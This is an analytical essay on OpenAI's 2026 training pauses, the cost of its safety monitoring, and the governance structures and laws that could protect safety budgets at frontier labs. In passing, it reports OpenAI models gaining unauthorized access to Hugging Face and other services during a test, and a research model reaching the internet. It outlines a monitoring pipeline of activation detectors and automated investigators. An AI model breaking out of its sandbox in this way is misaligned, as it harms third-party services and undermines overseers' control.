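In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved staff and computing time to safety. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI had previously held back finished models, but it could keep training during those delays. MTS's newsletter *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* cites GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for months before release.

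### What stopped and what continued

In July, OpenAI models gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face and four other services during a test. OpenAI immediately halted all frontier model runs on its research computers that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then checked the other workloads one by one before letting them resume.

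A second problem followed on August 7. Internal tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the July incident, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. According to Forlini, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra but still planned to release the model.

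OpenAI described the wider pause in its post of August 18.

| Work | During the pause | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks | Apparently resumed by August 18 |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold | Still on hold on August 26 |
| Other Astra training and evaluations | Many stopped | Resumed as they met new security rules |
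| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued | Continued |
| Products | Stayed on sale | OpenAI announced Astra in September |

The August 26 date comes from The Rundown AI. OpenAI's post doesn't give exact dates for the two weeks, which may have begun in July. Axios reported that by July 30, Altman had already said the Hugging Face incident forced the company to pause training.

OpenAI paused training a second time after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet in September. This pause applied to its most capable models. Training had resumed by October 24, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the pause began before the end of September, it lasted at least three weeks, longer than the better-known August pause. It is unclear whether the large run from August also resumed in October.

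### Where the staff and computing time went

The largest known transfer of staff was to security. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had assigned 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems, but he didn't say how many people that was. If OpenAI had at least 800 production engineers, it moved at least 200 people, as many as Olson estimated were on the company's entire safety staff in March. Brockman compared the effort to responding to an incident, which suggests that he expected many of the engineers to return to their usual work.

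Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety. Altman told Heath that significant amounts of computing and numbers of researchers had gone to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Altman grouped alignment research with monitoring, so his description doesn't show how much alignment research gained. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, told MTS that his job and those of many colleagues were increasingly shifting toward aligning the models.

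OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved research to more secure systems. This priority was valuable because, for several weeks, researchers had too few approved places to run experiments, whatever their budgets. But the need to move this work implies that the pause had interrupted some alignment experiments.

Much less is known about how OpenAI used the computing capacity that the pause freed. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the paused training normally used a tenth of that, the two-week pause freed about $190 million of capacity. Alignment researchers may have used some of it, but product teams and the research that continued may have used it too.

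### What monitoring costs

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the test results of August 7, OpenAI extended it to everything Astra does with tools.

The system first uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity for each token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

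Heath (2026) notes in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the cost of roughly 20% applies only to the inference being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's internal inference. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its computing it monitors but said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Even so, monitoring probably costs OpenAI more than its safety staff. Monitoring $600 million of inference, only 1.2% of the expected computing bill, would cost as much as the $120 million estimated earlier for the staff's yearly pay. Monitoring inference that made up 5% of the bill would cost $500 million a year.

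A pause lowers monitoring costs by reducing the amount of work to monitor, but raises them if the lab monitors a larger share of what remains. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of inference in training and evaluations, and monitors 30 of them at a cost of 6 units. If it halts half the work and monitors all the rest, the cost rises to 10 units. If it halts more than 70% of the work, monitoring all the rest costs less than 6 units. OpenAI's brief, partial pause probably raised its monitoring costs, while a long and nearly complete one might lower them.

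Safety costs also depend on how much the lab uses AI agents for other work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. A paused lab could keep many of those agents running and would still need to monitor them.

### How much went to long-term alignment research

Most of the increases that OpenAI has described in any detail were in security and monitoring.

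| | Security and monitoring | Long-term alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A quarter of production engineers, plus some researchers | Some researchers, number unknown, plus new job openings |
| Computing time | About 20% of the inference monitored | Unknown |
| Access to secure systems | Safety work moved first | Alignment work moved first |

OpenAI's post has a separate section on alignment, but most of the work it describes concerns models OpenAI was already training. For example, OpenAI was improving the systems that reward models during training and teaching models to be more honest about what they had done. This is important safety work, but it also makes products more reliable. OpenAI says it is "continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research", but it doesn't give an amount or claim an increase.

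The clearest evidence of long-term work is an OpenAI job posting that MTS describes. The company was looking for researchers to study the safety of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Possible projects included overseeing systems much more intelligent than people and finding ways to verify that labs were obeying an agreement to slow down, neither of which would help sell the next version of ChatGPT. But a job posting shows only that a company wants to hire, and the position may take months to fill.

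Security probably gained more because it was the quickest way to restart training. Once engineers had isolated a workload from the internet and set up monitoring, researchers could use it again. A study of whether much more capable models might deceive their developers would rarely help restart training. In the spending model, the release motive is strong for work that brings the next model closer, which during this pause was mostly security engineering.

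### What a short pause can show

The episode supports the idea that a lab spends more on safety when resuming training depends on meeting safety conditions. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman said "I suspect that from here on, we are going to be paced" by progress on alignment and safety. Brockman told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. If they were right, OpenAI had a strong motive to spend on safety so that it could release new models.

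However, the security incident might have led to much of this spending even without a pause. A company whose models have just broken into other companies' systems has good reason to move engineers to security. Nolan reports that Anthropic began moving its 150 product engineers in April, months before it halted any training. OpenAI's pause may have made the transfer easier by giving some staff less to do, but a single case isn't enough to separate the two effects.

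OpenAI also set the conditions itself. While its largest run was on hold, the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had sensible reasons to update the framework, since some of the theoretical risks in it had become practical problems. But a lab that can rewrite its own safety requirements has less need to spend money on meeting them than a lab that has to satisfy an outside evaluator.

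The case offers very little evidence about a pause lasting a year or more. OpenAI kept selling its products, its revenue kept growing that quarter, and it had a new model nearly ready. Altman expected to release more models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web. Managers therefore never had to decide whether to keep safety researchers while the lab had nothing new to sell.

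Investors, too, had reason to expect growth to continue. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and confidentially filed for a US share listing in June, according to ThePrint. Heath thought the market would probably have reacted strongly to the pause if OpenAI had already been public. Anthropic's share sale went well after a short halt, but neither company has had a long one, so it is unclear how investors would respond.

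### Was the pause public relations?

Skeptics had reason to question how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. The company announced the pause shortly after an embarrassing incident, while it was preparing to sell shares. It kept its products on sale and didn't cancel its next model. The Deep View called the slowdown commendable but also "good PR." Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety.

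Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he said companies needed to use the time to build serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. By that standard, a lab could spend heavily on detecting bad behavior and still neglect preventing it.

MTS argues in reply that OpenAI accepted a substantial cost to its short-term business. It presents the pause as strong evidence against the prediction that AI companies would never slow down unless forced to. OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in revenue, and Altman had admitted to TIME that its research on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had fallen behind. Delaying its largest training run could easily have widened the gap.

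OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total, so the size of the cost is hard to check. Experts told Forlini that investigating the Hugging Face incident had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. The higher figure is only 0.03% of the expected computing bill for 2026, but the delays and the monitoring probably cost far more, so the claim of a substantial cost is believable.

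Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested that OpenAI had another motive: keeping its staff. He considered the company's effort legitimate, but told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Retaining them is in OpenAI's own interest, though it can also protect safety research.

A pause can improve a company's reputation and still move hundreds of people to useful work. But if OpenAI acted mainly to reassure the public, it would have less reason to keep funding that work once attention moved elsewhere.

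### Did the added resources last into November?

The new security and monitoring practices appear to have lasted. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described isolated research environments, alignment testing and close monitoring of models inside the company as part of its standard approach. OpenAI's *Safety* news page also lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, announced on November 9. Both suggest continued investment, but neither shows whether monitoring still cost 20% as much as the inference it covered.

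OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors get a secure place to work on site and discussions with employees. The assessments could eventually give the public better evidence about safety work at OpenAI, particularly if the assessors can publish what they find about staffing and computing time.

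By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue had stopped rising, at least for a couple of months. The company announced new safety measures during this plateau, which is mildly encouraging. But it had probably planned them earlier, and two months without growth is too short a time to force difficult budget choices.

The evidence on staff is less encouraging. *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) reported the dismissals on October 1. Three people are only about 1.5% of Olson's estimate of 200, and the company's stated reason was unrelated to saving money. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended it as a response to a breach of trust. If the researchers are right, the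 dismissals could harm safety work much more than the loss of three salaries would.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of the transferred production engineers were still working on security in November, or how much computing power alignment research received before, during and after the pause. By then it had resumed training its most capable models, and on November 5 it announced a new one for cybersecurity work, GPT-6 Cyber. The researchers who had moved to alignment in August therefore had capabilities projects to return to again. Security and monitoring probably kept much of what they gained, because OpenAI needs them whenever it trains or runs a powerful model. It is unknown whether long-term alignment research kept its share.

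## Rules and promises that could protect safety spending

When OpenAI moved researchers to alignment in August 2026, it could still move them back at any time. Labs have made public promises about safety, adopted unusual ownership structures and come under new laws, but few of these deal with spending. How well they would protect a safety budget when money is short depends on who could enforce them and whether those people would want to.

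### OpenAI's promise of computing time

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date", for use over four years. This is probably the clearest safety budget promise a frontier lab has made. In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI closed the team, Fortune reported that the researchers had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down their requests for chips. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

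The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing and promises 20 of them to its safety team. If the lab has 1,000 units four years later, the promised 20 are only 2% of the total. If it spreads them over the four years, the team gets 5 units a year.

Nobody outside OpenAI's management could enforce the promise, because OpenAI made it in a blog post rather than a contract and no auditor measured how much computing power the team received. The researchers could complain or resign, but until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take back shares from former employees who criticized the company. If Fortune's report is right, OpenAI broke this promise while its revenue was growing fast, so a similar promise would offer little protection when revenue stops growing.

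### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's best-known promise gave its safety budget some protection. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, so managers who wanted to keep training had to pay for better safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if other developers did not.

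Anthropic now sets itself public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of them, which was to develop a way of finding prompts that get past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty program combined. Anthropic completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, so a published goal can apparently direct staff and money to safety. However, the company chooses its goals, judges whether it has met them and can change them. If money ran short, it could replace an expensive goal with a cheaper one.

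Dario Amodei's two essays on pacing contain few commitments that bind Anthropic alone. In the first, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. He left limits on the speed of AI progress to agreements between companies in democratic countries, and he left a global slowdown to governments. He wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks but gave no figure that anyone could hold the company to.

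In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety researchers could still use the model during those two weeks.

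The most important step for the safety budget is Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, which Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. The transfer would add a third to the 300 safety staff assumed earlier. But most of the teams that gave up engineers in the spring of 2026 could return to their usual work within months, and Deutscher mentions no minimum period for the new transfer.

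The training delay probably frees fewer people than it might seem, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone them by about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

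Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected an employee to expose a fake delay. The outside evaluators, who have now started work, are a more dependable check, though they could only report a broken promise and couldn't force Anthropic to keep it. Amodei calls the new steps voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time.

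### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider more than profit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come when that benefit becomes costly.

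Delaware law, which governs both companies, makes the duty hard to enforce. Members of the public can't sue, even if they are the people the company promised to help. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they jointly own 2% of it or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A few of the company's safety researchers could probably meet that requirement together.

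They would probably still lose. Directors meet their duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal interest in it and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Cutting alignment research to keep a company from running out of money would easily meet that standard. A court might object if directors never discussed the public purpose, but it is very unlikely to tell them how many researchers to employ.

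Public benefit status is more useful as a defense against shareholders who want higher profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's very high offer for the company in 2022. Directors of a public benefit corporation could more easily refuse such an offer. The status adds less protection for annual research budgets, because directors of ordinary companies already have broad freedom over them.

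### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides power among several kinds of shares, which Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Share class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | At most 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of the general vote |
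| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Public investors could not vote to cut the safety budget. They could pressure managers by selling shares, but they could not replace the directors against the founders' wishes. The founders lose their special share if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

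The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body most clearly meant to protect Anthropic's mission. It has five seats, and Anthropic designed it to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If managers cut alignment research, the trustees could object in private or in their commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat each year. To force a change, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the managers, and many of the researchers might have left by then.

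The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, before the share sale, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. The other three directors, two of them founders, could therefore have tied a vote. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, would then have broken the tie, though he is the person the trust would most likely be trying to restrain.

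A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out before the company's listing. The trust's designers described this arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) and explained that the required majority would grow over time. The shareholders' power is hard to assess because the trust agreement is not public. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

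The arrangement therefore protects the safety budget fairly well from outside investors, but much less well from the founders. If the founders decided that Anthropic could survive only by moving alignment researchers onto work on the next model, employees whose shares were losing value might well agree. Mowshowitz also regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, so they would probably depend on Anthropic's researchers to explain what a cut would damage.

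OpenAI's history gives another reason for caution, because its board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman but not enough support to run the company without him. The board fired him in November 2023, but he returned within days after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would survive a missed revenue target. The same question applies to the authority to protect a safety team.

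Anthropic put about 847 million shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund is for purposes such as donating to charities or helping workers who lose out because of AI, not for paying Anthropic's own safety researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research inside the business because the research also has commercial value. Anthropic owns the fund and might be able to change this. At the offering price, the shares would cover the assumed safety payroll for more than 180 years, but they would be worth much less in the kind of slump that would threaten the safety budget.

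### What the OpenAI Foundation controls

The OpenAI Foundation has more direct control over OpenAI than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, this nonprofit appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. It also has a safety and security committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, while Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

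The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated several of these terms and could go to court if OpenAI broke them. Anthropic's structure has no specific agreement that a public official can enforce. But it is unclear whether a smaller alignment team would count as a question of safety. An attorney general would have a strong case if OpenAI released an obviously dangerous model, but might have none if it left 20 research jobs unfilled for a year.

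The Foundation may not be very independent either. When the structure took effect, most of its directors also sat on the company's board, and most of its wealth was a stake of about 26% in OpenAI. A long pause that lowered OpenAI's valuation would make the Foundation poorer. It could pay outside researchers to continue work the lab had dropped, but they might not have access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

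### Why labs inside larger companies lack such a body

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have no trust or foundation because their parent companies never gave up control. Alphabet chooses the directors of DeepMind's British company, and those directors have no legal duty to weigh a public purpose equally with Alphabet's wishes. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google has even less reason to share control now that its models are built into Search and other main products.

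Public statements of purpose don't guarantee safety spending. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. At Meta, outside shareholders who wanted more safety research would have to persuade Mark Zuckerberg, who can outvote them.

### The jobs that current laws protect

Laws in California and the European Union require frontier labs to do some safety work. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

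| Work | California | European Union | During a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and following a risk plan | Required | In the EU's code of practice | Continues |
| Testing for catastrophic risks | Required as set out in the lab's plan | Required | Less of it, with no new models |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Required | Continues |
| Protecting models from theft | Required as set out in the lab's plan | Required | Continues |
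| Channel for employees to report dangers | Required | In the code of practice | Continues |
| Long-term alignment research | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A lab therefore couldn't dismiss all its testers, security engineers and incident investigators without breaking the law. Both sets of rules cover the danger that people lose control of an AI system, so the lab would also need some staff who could test for that. But it could end all its research on future systems and still comply. These laws also don't protect particular jobs, as Meta's cuts to its risk reviewers showed.

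The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a rule about budgets. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code sets no number for "appropriate", so a regulator could probably challenge a lab that had left one person in charge of all its testing, but would find it much harder to object to a cut from 60 people to 45.

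California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, less than the average yearly cost of one Anthropic employee. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a lab with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, more than five times the assumed safety payroll. A lab short of money would have good reason to keep the staff it needed to avoid a fine that large.

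California's law could also make a lab's own promises enforceable. If a lab's risk plan promised alignment research a certain amount of computing, the lab would have to provide it. The law also protects employees who report violations, which could have helped OpenAI's Superalignment researchers in 2023. However, a lab could still cut the promised amount openly, because the law lets it change its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

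### Laws that would make training depend on safety

Anthropic supported SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June 2026, Amodei considered transparency laws and similar measures "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for several dangers, including loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Labs would need more alignment expertise to pass such tests than they need under current law.

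His November proposals would give governments more power over training itself. Labs would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal on the same day, according to Deutscher.

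Of these ideas, this one would probably do the most to protect alignment research during a pause, because it would give a paused lab a strong motive to release and the lab couldn't save money by lowering its own standard.

Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but doubts that anyone can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid disputed judgments. That makes the effect on budgets harder to predict. A lab that didn't know what evidence an examiner would accept might spend heavily on alignment research as a precaution, or it might spend the money on lawyers instead.

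Labs would also still face pressure from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they follow every AI safety law. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability mostly protects spending on product safeguards, because a customer can sue over a model that has caused harm but not over a study that a lab never ran.

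### Quotas for safety and caps on capabilities

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Nobody can enforce this, and a third is far above the 6% of research computing that EconoTimes reports Anthropic uses for safety.

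Suppose a lab uses 6 units of research computing for safety and 94 for capabilities. During normal growth, meeting a quota of one third for safety without reducing capabilities research would mean raising safety research to 47 units, almost eight times as much. But the lab could also meet the quota by leaving safety research unchanged and cutting capabilities research to 12 units, which could easily happen during a pause. The quota would then require almost nothing of the lab, which might even be able to cut safety research and still comply.

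Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, propose that labs use no more than 15% of their computing for capabilities research. Labs would record what every chip was used for and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example of how a lab might shift its computing, capabilities research gets more than 15%.

| Share of a lab's computing | Before | After |
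|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety filters | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1% or 2% appears to be customer use that also helps train models, which counts toward the cap. Research that doesn't improve capabilities nearly triples, but customers get most of the computing that the lab takes from capabilities research.

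If revenue had stopped growing, customers might not want to buy 51% of the lab's computing, which would leave more for safety experiments at little extra cost. But the cap wouldn't require the lab to run them. The lab could leave the chips idle, or rent them out if its contracts allowed, and dismiss the researchers who would have used them. Dean and Larsen designed the cap to slow AI development, not to protect jobs in safety research. They estimate it would slow development by about a year if it started in January 2027.

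### Would labs relabel their research?

A quota gives labs a reason to call more of their work safety research. The lab with 94 units of capabilities research could meet the one-third target by relabeling about 28 of them. It might start with training that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A lab under financial pressure would be tempted to relabel because doing so costs almost nothing. The public would see a large rise in reported safety spending even though the lab's work had not changed.

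Dean and Larsen reply that their strict rule counts mixed work of this kind as capabilities research. Labs would log details of each job, such as who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what model and data. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define and that many cases are difficult. But they think the exact definition matters little as long as labs can't use the exempt category for work that greatly improves their models.

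The 15% cap is a good rule if the aim is to slow AI development. It is less good at protecting safety budgets, because research that improves both safety and capabilities would have to compete for space under the cap. A manager choosing which projects to keep would probably favor those that did most for the next model, so a rule meant to help safety could take computing away from some useful alignment research.

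An auditor who checks only computing could also miss cuts to staff. A lab might dismiss half of its alignment researchers and use the same number of chips to run automated tests whose results few people read. To prevent this during a pause, a rule would need to protect an amount of work rather than a share. For example, it could require a lab to keep as many alignment researchers as in the year before and give them as much computing. The rule would still have to define alignment research, and a lab close to bankruptcy might be unable to comply.
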